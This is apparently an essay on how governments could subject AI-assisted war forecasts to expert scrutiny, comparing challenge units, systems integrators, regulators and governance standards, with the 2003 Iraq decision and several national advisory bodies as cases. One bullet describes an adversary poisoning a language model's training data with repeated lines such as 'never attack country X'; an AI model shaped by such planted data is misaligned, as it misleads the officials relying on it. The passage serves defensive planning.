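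Better-qualified people may still be unable to correct a badly designed system. Years of studying a neighbouring country's army, for example, won't help an expert much if the system shows only a percentage. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses, as if the pair would then have the strengths of both. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, show that these arrangements depend on many technical design decisions and often fail for reasons outside the person's control. They warn against making scapegoats of the people involved.

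### A duty to challenge

Yee-Kuang Heng, a professor of public policy at the University of Tokyo, worries about groupthink, in which people stop questioning a view because everyone around them seems to share it. A confident AI forecast could easily become such a view. In his brief for Erskine's report, he recommends a challenge function, a unit or role that must contest the prevailing assessment before anyone decides. He suggests that Australia build one into its net assessment work, which compares the country's strengths with those of possible adversaries, and use it to challenge intelligence that analysts produce with AI. He also wants agencies to routinely question AI output in normal times, so that they are used to doing it in a crisis.

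In 2018 the British Ministry of Defence published *The Good Operation*, a handbook that responded to the Iraq Inquiry's criticism of groupthink. It tells staff that everyone can challenge a plan and explains how to make a "reasonable challenge". In 2022 the ministry set up an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge to test assumptions through wargames, outside commissions and red teams, which attack a plan as an opponent would. Defence Intelligence in turn supplies information to rebut the office's reports.

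The American examples are older. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment disputed the CIA's estimate of the share of the Soviet economy spent on defence, and the estimate turned out to be wrong. In 1976 Team B, a group of outside experts led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, re-examined the CIA's assessment of Soviet military power, and the CIA revised its estimates.

A unit of this kind could challenge AI forecasts with few changes to how it works. In the border case, a challenger might write the strongest argument that the neighbour was only holding an exercise, and the intelligence chief would have to answer it before the cabinet met. Software could help. The US intelligence research agency IARPA is developing REASON, a system that looks for weak reasoning and overlooked evidence in analysts' reports. But a second model trained on much the same text as the first may miss the same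 things.

A red team in a remote office has little influence, while one too close to the people it criticises may start to think like them. Such a unit also needs protection from its own minister. In March 2025 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to dissolve the Office of Net Assessment and draw up a plan for rebuilding it.

A challenge doesn't always favour restraint, either. Team B argued that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union, but much of Team B's own account of the threat later proved exaggerated. Before the invasion of Iraq, the Pentagon's Office of Special Plans offered a different interpretation of the intelligence on Iraq and al-Qaeda. Douglas Feith, the official responsible for the office, said that it was healthy to criticise the CIA, while Senator Carl Levin accused the office of manipulating intelligence to support the administration's policy.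 A leader who wanted a war could similarly use a challenge function against a forecast that supported waiting. One safeguard would be to require a challenge to every major assessment, whatever its conclusion, so that a minister can't order challenges only to unwelcome ones.

### Futures literacy

Heng also proposes education in AI literacy and futures literacy. AI literacy means knowing roughly how a model works and where it tends to fail. Futures literacy is the skill of imagining several different futures and using them to question assumptions about the present. Heng wants to combine them because a model learns from past events, and its users need to be able to imagine outcomes that its data don't contain.

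Some governments already teach this, though seldom with AI in mind. In Britain's Cosmic Bazaar tournament, 1,300 civil servants answered forecasting questions, such as whether China would invade Taiwan. The British defence laboratory Dstl commissioned P. W. Singer and August Cole to write short stories about future threats. In one, "The AI of Beresford Bridge", over-eager commanders experiment with AI systems and break the rules of war. In role-playing games, officials play American or Chinese leaders deciding how to use AI. A designer could adapt these games to a decision on going to war.

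Tournaments also produce scores. If civil servants and a forecasting model answered the same questions over several years, a cabinet would know which had done better and on what kinds of question. It would also have human forecasts made without the software, which is one of the conditions for meaningful control. Most of the questions would have to be about events smaller than wars, so a good score would be only indirect evidence of how well either could forecast an invasion.

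The people with the most influence on the decision are the least likely to attend a course. In a report for British intelligence, the Alan Turing Institute proposed short expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings that rely on AI-assisted intelligence. The briefings would be optional, so a leader who saw no need for one could skip it.

### Integrators and the standards proposed for them

A misleading display is easier to correct a year before a crisis than during one, when even well-trained people find correction hard. According to the Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions*, battlefield operators who try to override a system in a fast-moving situation have the same gaps in information as the machine and can process far less data.

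That earlier work falls to integrators, who link a system's developers to its users. Müller and colleagues include project managers, lawyers, systems engineers and specialists in how people use machines in this group. Integrators have to understand both developers and users, who often know little about each other's work. For example, when the US military tried out planning software in the early 2000s, users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the flexible but complicated method that the developers had built.

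Müller and colleagues use the Battle of Midway to show the harm that poor integration can do. In 1942 American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese naval messages meant Midway. The Americans broadcast a false report that the island was short of water, and soon intercepted a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. Such codes can be mathematically sound, but the Japanese users had repeated a codeword, a mistake that better training might have prevented.

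For AI that advises on war, Müller and colleagues offer ten "pillars", a checklist that runs from whether to use AI at all to what to do in an emergency. They apply it to a government that wants to use an off-the-shelf language model:

- **Training data:** an adversary could fill millions of web pages with the line "never attack country X" for the model to learn from. Integrators should find out what they can about the data, though the supplier may reveal little.

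- **Feedback:** if a rival government also takes advice from a language model, integrators might limit how quickly recommendations can turn into action, to slow down an escalating exchange.
- **Emergencies:** someone needs a central means of switching the model off.

Müller and colleagues also propose standards for integrators' work. Integrators would receive mandatory training when they start, and minimum standards would define their responsibilities. A code of conduct would set out who is accountable when something goes wrong, ideally in terms that allies could share. Regular discussions with users would continue throughout the system's service, and contracts would define integration as safety-critical work rather than a junior technical post. These demands are sensible, but nobody has yet worked out what the training should contain. The pillars come from work on ethics in mathematics,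 and their use in industry and teaching is only limited evidence that they would help a ministry preparing for war.

Integrators have an unusual kind of power, because a complicated system won't work without them. An engineer who refuses to connect a forecasting model to a live satellite feed can delay the model more effectively than a committee can. Müller and colleagues leave open whether integrators should use this power to influence decisions on war. The power is also fragile, since a senior user can overrule them, as Congress overruled the US Army by buying Abrams tanks the army didn't want.

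The obscurity of integrators makes accountability harder. In an earlier version of the article, Müller and colleagues noted that people usually blame "design faults" or "user error" when a system fails. If the model was sound and the minister sensible, an inquiry that looked only for those would miss an error in the connection between them. Integrators might escape blame they deserved, or their warnings about the problem might go undiscovered.

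### A safety regulator

Assaad and Williams want more formal control over which systems governments use. They define safety as "freedom from harm or other undesirable outcomes", and count an unnecessary war among those outcomes. The expert reviews they recommend could lead to a decision not to use a system. An independent regulator could make sure that these reviews took place before a system was used and again whenever an agreed trigger occurred, and that the ministry applied the safeguards.

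Assaad and Williams suggest looking at how other high-hazard technologies, such as nuclear power, are controlled. A nuclear operator typically has to convince a regulator that a plant is safe before it opens, and the regulator can inspect the plant and order it to close. A similar arrangement would help with AI advice because the ministry that had paid for a warning system and wanted to use it would no longer be the only judge of whether it was good enough.

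The comparison with nuclear power has limits that Assaad and Williams partly acknowledge. Engineers can't test a forecast of war thousands of times, as they can a valve. In peacetime, a regulator could check a system's security, the age of its data and its false alarms. It couldn't certify that the system would detect the next war, but a minister told that the system was certified might assume that it had.

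A regulator would also have to decide whether false alarms or missed attacks matter more. Assaad and Williams ask who gets to determine what counts as harm. A regulator that feared being blamed for a needless war might set the limit on false alarms so low that the system missed a real invasion.

Governments may also refuse to give an outside regulator access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has no authority over nuclear weapons or military reactors. Even with full access, a regulator of war-advice software might have missed the false report about the Chinese ship. The analyst used a chatbot, and a regulator that reviewed only systems built to advise on force would have had no reason to examine it.

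### A minimum standard for military organisations

Rules for everyone's ordinary work might have reached that analyst. In *AI Governance for Military Decision Making*, Osoba proposes a minimal governance standard that adapts lessons from private companies to defence. He treats military organisations as complex adaptive systems, in which people and machines keep adjusting to one another, and the spread of AI as a shock to those systems. He argues that even a few rules could encourage a culture of accountability that combines technical knowledge with the judgement needed to apply contested ideas. He also recommends regular red-team exercises to find blind spots introduced by AI.

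A ministry might begin by requiring a list of the AI systems in use, a named owner for each, a label on every document that AI helped to write, and a simple way to report errors. Short rules like these are more likely to be followed in a crisis than long ones, and Osoba himself warns that slow procedures could weaken deterrence.

A standard has no staff of its own, so it depends on commanders to enforce it. Companies that adopt voluntary AI rules also face pressure from customers, courts and outside regulators, but such pressure is much weaker inside a defence ministry. Writing general principles is also easier than turning them into instructions. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 sets out principles but doesn't yet define an operational standard for commanders who use AI recommendations.

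Allies may not adopt the same rules either. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025), in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, observe that militaries' internal controls vary in strength between states, and that states harmonise them only as far as this brings a military advantage. Allies that share warnings of attack could gain such an advantage and so have more reason than rivals to agree on a standard, since each ally would want to know how another had tested the system behind a warning.

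### The designs compared

The proposals leave many details open, so some entries in this table are inferences from each design's main features, especially the entries on what the design could stop.

| Design | Where it sits | When it acts | What it can stop | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI department | Beside the military's own branches, with links to government, law and industry | In peacetime and during a crisis | Nothing by right, unless the state lets it refuse to vouch for a forecast | The director for the advice, the cabinet for the decision |
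| Experts in the loop | Among the decision-makers | During the decision | The decision itself, if leaders need their agreement | The experts and the political leaders together |
| Challenge function | In a defence ministry or intelligence agency | Before an assessment reaches ministers | Nothing, though it can make analysts defend their view | The unit for its challenge, the analysts for the assessment |
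| Integrators | Between developers and users | From the first specification to the end of maintenance | The connection of an unsuitable system, unless a senior user overrules them | Integrators for how the system fits, once rules define their duties |
| Independent regulator | Outside the ministry that uses the system | Before use and after a trigger for review | The use of a system, if the law lets it withhold approval | The regulator for its approval, the ministry for how it uses the system |
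| Governance standard | Throughout the military | In everyday work | Uses that break the rules, if commanders enforce them | The owner whom the standard names |

No single way of organising expert scrutiny covers every stage from a system's development to its use. A regulator might approve a warning system but not know how the cabinet later used it, while an expert advising the cabinet can't fix problems in data that the developers chose years before.

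### What one body can combine

Some of these jobs fit together easily. An AI department could employ integrators, write the military's minimum standard and train officials to use it, because all three tasks help people to use AI well. Staff who had installed a system would be good at explaining its faults to ministers. Sienknecht seems to have something like this in mind, since she lists integrators among the department's members and co-wrote the work on integrators.

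Advising on a system conflicts with certifying it. If the department's staff spend a year helping the army choose a warning system and correct its faults, and then have to decide whether the system is safe, they are judging their own work. The prospect of certification would also change what people tell them. An engineer may admit to an adviser that the false alarm rate doubled last winter, but tell a certifier only what the law requires. The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated until 1974, when Congress abolished the commission and gave its regulatory work to a new body.

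In a state with a regulator, the AI department should therefore give up the power to approve software. The regulator would approve a system for a type of task, and the department could still refuse to vouch for a particular forecast if it fell outside that approval or relied on unsound data.

Challenging an assessment also conflicts with sharing in the decision. A challenger has to be free to press a case that may well be wrong, and an expert who has to help a cabinet reach agreement by a deadline has a reason to drop objections. The challengers could use the department's access to data and its technical staff, as long as nobody who had approved the forecast was responsible for challenging it.

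A small country may not have enough people for separate bodies, since few experts understand machine learning, know an adversary's army well and hold a security clearance. It could instead divide one office into teams and bar members from judging systems they had worked on. Similarly, *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI*, which proposes a review body inside Google, would have staff withdraw from reviews of their own deals. The body could delay a deal by up to ten days, and the company would have to give notice before dissolving it and disclose any breaches still outstanding. A similar notice and disclosure rule would be useful for a challenge unit whose minister wanted to close it because of its criticism. Barring individuals is a weaker safeguard than having separate bodies, though, because colleagues in a small office share a director and a budget.

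A government with limited money could sensibly begin with a minimum standard and well-trained integrators, then give existing analysts a duty to challenge. These measures cost less than a new regulator and would cover the office chatbots that officials already use. They would do less for the president who has 40 minutes to decide, because he needs someone in the room who knows what the 80 per cent figure is based on and has the standing to ask for another day.

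## How existing advisory bodies have performed

No government appears to have given an AI body a formal role in deciding whether to go to war. The closest is probably the British Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, a group of officials and outside experts set up in 2021. The panel advises on the ministry's principles and policies for AI, not on particular decisions to fight, and the ministry may have replaced it in 2026. The British Prime Minister's AI Taskforce is closer to the people who make those decisions, but the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) presents it as a way to change how government works. A state could have a body with a formal role in secret, and the classified annex to President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 might provide for one.

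Evidence about how an AI department would perform has to come from bodies with other tasks. The best-documented case is the advice that British ministers received before they joined the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The ministers had to judge a hidden threat from uncertain intelligence, although no AI was involved. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), an independent committee, published cabinet records and policy advice that governments normally keep secret.

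### Iraq: how the intelligence became certain

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) writes assessments for ministers from material collected by the intelligence agencies. Since the 1991 Gulf War, its members had believed that Saddam Hussein kept some chemical and biological weapons and hid them from inspectors. They expressed this belief cautiously in their assessments, but much of that caution disappeared when the government began to make its case in public.

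In March 2002 Jack Straw, the British Foreign Secretary, read a draft public paper on four countries with dangerous weapons programmes. He asked whether Iraq should come first, and wrote that the paper had to show "why there is an exceptional threat from Iraq" but did "not quite" do this yet. Iraq's capabilities had changed little. Two weeks later, officials warned him that the evidence would not persuade the public of an imminent threat, and the government put off publication.

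Prime Minister Tony Blair announced on 3 September that the government would publish a dossier on Iraq after all, and it came out three weeks later. His office asked the Secret Intelligence Service for extra material, and the service produced a new report on 11 September. The weapons experts in the Defence Intelligence Staff, who could have assessed that report, did not see it. Brian Jones, who led the branch for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, recorded his reservations in a minute on 19 September, the day the JIC met to agree the text. His chemical weapons expert wrote another the next day. The Iraq Inquiry found no evidence that the committee's other members knew about either minute.

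In his foreword to the dossier, Blair wrote that the intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The JIC had judged, but had not established, only that Iraq was producing chemical and biological agents, the substances that go into such weapons. The Inquiry found no sign that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text, but it said the JIC, having accepted ownership of the dossier, should have pointed out the difference between the foreword and its own judgement.

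UN inspectors returned to Iraq that November and found no stockpiles. The JIC attributed this to Iraqi skill at concealment, and took Iraq's denial that it had the weapons as more evidence of deceit. Neither the JIC nor policymakers examined the possibility that Iraq had none. Nobody asked the committee to review its judgements after September 2002, and it did not offer to, although the chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported on 7 March 2003 that his teams were now able to do their work. Intelligence of this kind fails the tracking test that philosophers apply to machines, because the committee would have reported weapons whether or not they existed.

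The JIC was right about Iraq's relations with terrorists, and this made little difference either. It had advised in November 2001 that Iraq was unlikely to co-operate with al-Qaeda in practice and that there was no credible evidence of Iraq passing weapons technology to terrorists. Blair nevertheless warned the House of Commons on 18 March 2003 that Saddam Hussein would give weapons to terrorists. The Inquiry found no basis in the assessments for treating Iraq as that sort of threat.

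### Iraq: legal advice that arrived late

The Security Council had authorised the Gulf War in 1990, and in Resolution 1441 of November 2002 it gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm. The main legal question was whether the 1990 authorisation would revive automatically if Iraq failed to take that opportunity, or whether the Council had to decide again. The Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, had to answer it. He was both the government's chief legal adviser and a member of the government.

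| Date | What happened | Who received the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2002 | Officials formally request advice, but tell Goldsmith not to answer yet | |
| 14 January 2003 | Goldsmith gives Blair a draft | Not the Foreign or Defence Secretary |
| 17 January | The government decides to deploy large ground forces | |
| 30 January | Goldsmith sends further advice | Nobody outside the Prime Minister's office |
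| 7 March | Goldsmith gives formal written advice | Blair, a few other ministers and the military chiefs |
| 13 March | Goldsmith settles on a firmer view | |
| 17 March | The Cabinet endorses the ultimatum to Iraq | The Cabinet sees a short public statement of the legal basis |
| 20 March | The invasion begins | |

In his formal advice of 7 March, Goldsmith wrote that "a reasonable case" could be made for going to war without another resolution. He added that he wouldn't be confident of winning in court and that a second resolution was the safest course. The advice was useful because it told Blair how strong the argument was and where it might fail. But British troops were already deploying, and the head of the armed forces, Admiral Boyce, wanted to know whether he could lawfully order them in. The government's senior civil service lawyer also asked for a clear answer. On 13 March Goldsmith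 concluded that the "better view" was that no further resolution was needed.

Boyce's request was reasonable, since soldiers need a definite answer on whether an order is lawful. But the ministers deciding whether to give the order needed to know about the legal doubt.

Goldsmith's conclusion also depended on Iraq having in fact failed to take its final opportunity. He had told Blair on 7 March that this would require "hard evidence", and that the inspectors' views would be "highly significant". On 14 March his office asked Blair to confirm that Iraq was in further breach. A private secretary replied the next day that this was the Prime Minister's "unequivocal view". The letter did not mention the inspectors, and Blair had not sought considered advice on the evidence. Blair was relying on Goldsmith for the law, but Goldsmith accepted Blair's view of the facts, and no independent person checked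 whether those facts met the legal test. The same check could be missing if an AI department certified that a warning system was suitable for detecting an imminent attack, but left ministers to decide whether an attack was imminent.

The Cabinet did not have Goldsmith's legal advice of 7 March when it met on 17 March. Several ministers there had read it, but none asked why his view had changed. Most of the ministers who later gave evidence thought his job was simply to say whether the war was lawful. The Inquiry concluded that the Cabinet had not been misled, but that ministers should have been told about the legal uncertainties before making such a serious decision.

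### Iraq: why dissent had so little effect

Many people disagreed. Sir Michael Wood, the Foreign Office's chief legal adviser, told Foreign Secretary Jack Straw in January 2003 that invading Iraq without the Security Council's authority would be unlawful. Straw replied that he noted the advice but did not accept it. Wood's deputy, Elizabeth Wilmshurst, resigned in March, as did Robin Cook, a former Foreign Secretary still in the Cabinet. Cook said in his resignation speech that Iraq probably had no weapons of mass destruction "in the commonly understood sense of the term". The Iraq Inquiry cites him as proof that a minister could reach a different conclusion from the same information.

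The dissenters had no meeting at which somebody had to answer them. The cabinet committee on defence and overseas policy had last discussed Iraq in March 1999. Blair made most of the decisions with one or two ministers and a few officials, sometimes without minutes. Iraq came up at 26 Cabinet meetings in the year before the invasion, but ministers discussed the policy substantively at only five. The same government had been able to hold regular ministerial discussions before, with 46 meetings on terrorism and Afghanistan in the months after September 2001. Lord Turnbull, Blair's Cabinet Secretary, said Blair wanted to "move fast" and not spend long on resolving conflicts.

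The Inquiry lists 11 points, the first in December 2001, at which a group of ministers should have discussed the policy using agreed written advice. In July 2002, Blair sent President Bush a note promising "I will be with you, whatever" before the Foreign and Defence Secretaries had seen it. By the last of the 11 points, in March 2003, events were following the American timetable, and any minister who objected was opposing an operation that was about to begin.

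Better procedures might not have stopped the war. Blair told the Inquiry that the Cabinet discussed the options "again and again and again" and that most members agreed with him. The Commons backed him by 412 votes to 149. American forces would almost certainly have invaded without Britain. The Inquiry thought the circumstances were unlikely to recur and that most of its lessons about the decision to go to war applied only to Iraq, except for those on how ministers decide together. But it also found that Britain could still have stayed out in mid-March, and that war was not a last resort at that point.

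The British advisers had expertise and security clearance, and most had close access to the Prime Minister. Their advice was weak because he controlled when they gave it and who read it, and because nobody was responsible for re-examining an assessment once the government had used it in public. A Prime Minister would have the same control over an AI forecast.

### Britain's AI ethics panel

The ministry's panel first met in March 2021. According to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021), it was to provide "honest and open advice and scrutiny" but have no formal power to make decisions. It would eventually meet quarterly, and the ministry would reveal its existence later. The panel had met 11 times by the end of 2025, compared with about 20 if it had met every quarter.

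The Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel has included sharp critics as well as suppliers. The Ministry of Defence (2024) listed an ethicist from Portsmouth, an engineer from the arms company BAE Systems and a foreign officer on exchange at the Pentagon's AI centre, who attended in a personal capacity. The ministry's second most senior civil servant chaired the panel. Richard Moyes of Article 36, the group that first demanded meaningful human control, attended in December 2025. This mixture is close to the one Sienknecht recommends for an AI department. Drone Wars UK's *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee* (2023) reports that Lord Browne, a former Defence Secretary, called it "a hybrid panel" when a House of Lords committee questioned one of its members, Mariarosaria Taddeo of Oxford.

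The ministry credits the panel's expertise with having "underpinned" the five ethical principles for AI that it published in 2022. This is the clearest case of the panel's influence, though the ministry is the only source for it. Turning the principles into instructions took longer. The detailed guidance was still in draft, with "not yet a distinct sense of a clear direction", according to papers that a campaign group obtained under freedom of information law and that are described in Drone Wars UK's *Military AI MoD's timid approach to challenging ethical issues* (2023). The ministry issued more detailed rules in 2024, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

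The same papers showed that independent members had repeatedly asked for openness while the ministry refused to release the minutes. The ministry changed course within weeks. At the panel's sixth meeting, in September 2023, the chairman said that the ministry wanted to publish minutes proactively and that interest in the panel was growing because of the Lords inquiry (Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023)). By February 2025 the ministry was publishing them routinely (Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 19 February 2025* (2025)). It seems to have taken a parliamentary committee and a campaign group to get the minutes published.

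The meeting of 3 December 2025 came closest to discussing decisions to go to war. Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute spoke about decision-support systems in targeting. He argued that a false output does harm only if a person believes and acts on it, so safeguards should concentrate on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore it. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record a warning, in the discussion that followed, that systems used long before a targeting decision can have an "invisible" influence on it. They also record a suggestion that future doctrine cover how to trace which AI systems informed a series of smaller actions, and what checks there had been. Both points apply equally to AI systems used in preparing a cabinet paper.

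Eleven months later, a freedom of information request showed that the ministry doesn't centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify its output (Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). The panel's advice concerned military operations, not office papers, so this isn't a flat rejection of it. But a British minister reading a policy paper on a possible war might have no way to find out which parts came from a chatbot.

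By then, nearly ten months had passed since the panel's previous meeting. A reorganisation of the ministry had left the panel without a confirmed future chair, and the Chief Scientific Adviser was standing in. Members said that the ministry could make more time for them, and the chair promised a plan for regular meetings. In the autumn of 2026, Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* stated that the ministry had replaced the panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group", though the ministry's web page still described the old panel as active in August. The campaigners interpret the new name as a preference for experts over ethics. That is possible, but the name is weak evidence of what the group does. They also report that a new taskforce has £100 million to speed up military AI and is exempt from the usual financial and procedural controls. This matters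 more than the name, because a panel that advises on general policy can't do much about a programme that ministers have excused from normal procedure.

### American, French and Australian bodies

Outside advisers had an early success in the United States. The Defense Innovation Board, drawn largely from technology companies and universities, proposed five ethical principles for military AI in October 2019, and the Defense Secretary adopted them four months later. The staff responsible for applying the principles worked in the Pentagon's central AI office, which became the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022. These staff published a toolkit for project managers in 2023. As insiders, they could see new projects better than an outside panel could, but their office's main job was to expand the department's use of AI.

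The office still exists, but it has less standing and different instructions. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved it from directly under the deputy secretary to the research and engineering branch. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that redefined "responsible AI". He wanted models without ideological "tuning" and without suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses, and he ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. The false report about the Chinese ship came a few months later. If CNN's sources were right, the military had no common standard for verifying AI output, even though it had a central AI office.

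France's defence ethics committee is more like a council of elders, considering broad questions for the armed forces minister, who has published its opinions. Florence Parly, then the minister, set it up in January 2020 with 18 civilian and military members under a senior judge from the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court. In 2021 it rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted weapons with some autonomy under human command. Parly had announced much the same position two years earlier, in the speech where she promised to create the committee, so it is hard to tell how much difference the opinion made. The committee also advises a minister, while the president decides whether to send French forces into action.

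Australia's civilian rules on government AI, in force since 2024, exempt the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies. Any AI board inside one of those agencies therefore works mainly under the agency's own rules, and outsiders have little to judge it by. Officials acknowledge that some of the policy is unfinished. When asked whether a human decision-maker could keep up with an AI-guided cyber attack, Peter Anstee of the Department of Home Affairs said this was something "we're currently grappling with" (Breaking Defense's *Aussies grappling with AI's role in cyber threat decision making*). The nine officials who commented on the recommendations of Erskine's policy report came from four departments, and included the navy's director of warfare innovation and the defence department's director of net assessments. None came from the Prime Minister's department or an intelligence agency,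 where AI advice on a war would most likely be written and read.

Australia has a strong general watchdog for its intelligence agencies, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, which parliament created in 1986. The office can enter agencies' premises and compel officials to produce documents and testify. The Prime Minister must consult the opposition leader before appointing an Inspector-General. Agency heads must tell the Inspector-General how they have acted on its recommendations, and it can report inadequate action to the Prime Minister. It checks whether agencies act lawfully and properly, and doesn't advise on going to war. But it could look into a problem that Shiri Krebs of Deakin University described at the event where Anstee spoke. Intelligence analysts had told her in interviews that their skills were eroding as AI took over collection and analysis.

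### What separates the stronger bodies from the weaker

Any comparison of these bodies has to be rough, because there are only five, from four allied democracies, and none has had to judge an AI forecast while a cabinet waited for advice. The sample is also skewed towards failure. The Iraq war led to a 2.6-million-word inquiry because it went badly, but when advisers quietly persuade a government not to go to war, there is almost no public record.

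| Body | Independence | Timing | Access | Duty to respond | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Attorney General, 2003 | Member of the government | Formal advice two weeks before the invasion | Legal papers, but relied on the Prime Minister for a crucial fact | None that made ministers discuss his doubts | Permanent office |
| British AI ethics panel | Mostly outsiders, with an official in the chair | While policy is in draft, at long intervals | Briefings from the ministry | No formal duty apparent | Reportedly replaced in 2026 |
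| Pentagon responsible-AI staff | Employees of the department | During development and purchase | Good, within the department's projects | Depends on their superiors | Office remains, with new priorities |
| French defence ethics committee | Appointed by the minister | Before or after the minister takes a position | Not clear from outside | None apparent | Depends on the minister |
| Australian Inspector-General | Set up by law | Regular inspections, and inquiries after the event | Can compel evidence | Agencies must report what they did | Only parliament can abolish it |

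Independence alone seems to matter less than one might expect. The British defence panel included critics who spoke freely, but they saw what the ministry chose to show them about twice a year. Governments can also grant independence fairly easily. The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, which advises on AI in British public services and first met in March 2026, has an independent chair and 14 outside members, and ministers attend. A civil servant chaired the defence panel throughout its recorded existence. An outside chair might have been able to call the meetings that members wanted.

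The Australian Inspector-General has access and a right to a response, which the other bodies mostly lack. These powers would have helped in 2003. If the rules had required Jones's reservations to go to every member of the JIC, or Goldsmith's advice of 7 March to go to the whole Cabinet, somebody would at least have had to explain why they didn't matter. This supports giving an AI department automatic notice of forecasts and a right to a written answer. However, the Inspector-General has these powers partly because it usually works after the event, when an agency has less to lose by waiting. None of the bodies discussed here has both these powers and a role in urgent decisions.

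The Inquiry quotes Sir Percy Cradock, a former JIC chairman, whose view of intelligence bears on where to put such a department. He thought intelligence and policy belonged in "separate but adjoining rooms, with communicating doors and thin partition walls". Analysts who are too far from ministers write papers that nobody uses, and those who are too close tell ministers what they want to hear. The French committee is somewhat too far from ministers, and the JIC was too close in September 2002.

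An advisory body's survival depends heavily on who created it. The British panel was not even a formal board within the ministry, so ending it would take no vote and little explanation. In *MOD Arm's Length Bodies Reforms*, a statement on reforms to other British defence bodies, Pollard (2026) promised that ministers would continue to receive independent expert advice "where it is required", but ministers decide where that is. Hegseth needed only an order to close the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. A law gives more protection, but even then a government can leave a post vacant, cut the budget or stop asking for advice. In 2002, Blair left the committee on defence and overseas policy in place but did not hold a meeting of it on Iraq.

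## Speed, secrecy and dependence on AI suppliers

Even a prime minister who wants an AI department's advice may not be able to get it. During a missile attack there may be no time to ask. In a slower crisis, the department may find that nobody kept the records it needs, or that a foreign company controls the software and won't let anyone examine it.

### How long governments have

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine takes much less. Officers need part of that time to detect the launch, check the warning and contact the president. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoir, *An American Life* (1990), that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond to "a blip on a radar scope". Even if the White House could reach advisers, they might have no part in the decision because the US president alone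 has the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, as Erskine and Miller note.

Cyber attacks can do damage faster than missiles but usually leave more time to decide on a response. In June 2017 NotPetya, malicious software that Western governments later blamed on Russia's military, brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds, according to Andy Greenberg in *Wired* (2018). The United States and Britain took nearly eight months to accuse Russia publicly. Only software could have contained the attack that quickly, but no government had to decide whether to retaliate in so short a time.

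Decisions to intervene abroad usually take longer still. In August 2013, the House of Commons voted against British strikes on Syria eight days after a chemical attack near Damascus. The first point at which the Iraq Inquiry thought ministers should have met was in December 2001, 15 months before the invasion of Iraq.

| Decision | Time available | What an AI department could do in that time |
|---|---|---|
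| Whether to launch nuclear weapons before incoming missiles land | About 6 minutes, by Reagan's account | Nothing |
| Whether to cut off a network under attack | Seconds | Nothing |
| Whether to answer a cyber attack with force | Usually days to months | Check the evidence about who was responsible |
| Whether to join air strikes, as over Syria in 2013 | 8 days | Trace the sources of a forecast and get an independent estimate |
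| Whether to join an invasion, as in Iraq | 15 months | Review the forecasts several times as the evidence changes |

No committee could meet in time for the first two decisions, or to stop a fight between two countries' underwater vehicles. Nuclear forces that can survive an attack are more useful than faster advice, but Erskine and Miller warn that AI may make them easier to find. Better surveillance could expose mobile missile launchers, and better ocean sensors could expose submarines.

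Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) compare how much time different military tasks allow for explaining what AI has done. Underwater, a system often has to identify a threat or avoid a mine in real time, so its operator needs an immediate explanation. In space, decisions about avoiding a collision take hours or days, which leaves time for detailed audits before and after a mission. An AI department could likewise prepare several versions of its review, from a one-hour check of the data to a study lasting weeks.

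### How slow rules could invite an attack

Osonde Osoba favours rules for military AI, but in his brief for Erskine's policy report he raises a scenario in which inefficient rules slow a state's decisions and so weaken deterrence.

Suppose a rival could seize and fortify an island in 24 hours. The defending state needs 6 hours to assess a warning, 6 hours for the cabinet to decide, and 8 hours to get its aircraft to the island. The aircraft would arrive after 20 hours, in time to stop the rival, so the rival doesn't try. The state then introduces a 12-hour review of every warning that relies on AI. Its aircraft would now arrive after 32 hours, 8 hours too late, and the rival may decide that the island is worth taking, even though the defender's forces are as strong as before.

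The state could avoid most of the delay by doing the long review in peacetime. If the department had already approved the warning system for this task, it might need only an hour during the crisis to check that the satellite feed was working and that a second alarm came from a different source. The aircraft would then arrive after 21 hours.

The state could also send the aircraft while the department worked and withhold only the order to fire. Something like this happened with the Chinese ship in spring 2026, when American officials found the error after aircraft had taken off. But a rival may mistake such preparations for an attack, so this works best with steps that are easy to reverse and don't look threatening.

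Osoba's scenario is hypothetical, and deterrence doesn't depend only on speed, because the rival might still fear a counterattack a month later. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) finds much hype in claims that military AI could transform deterrence. The claim that a few hours of review would ruin deterrence deserves similar scepticism.

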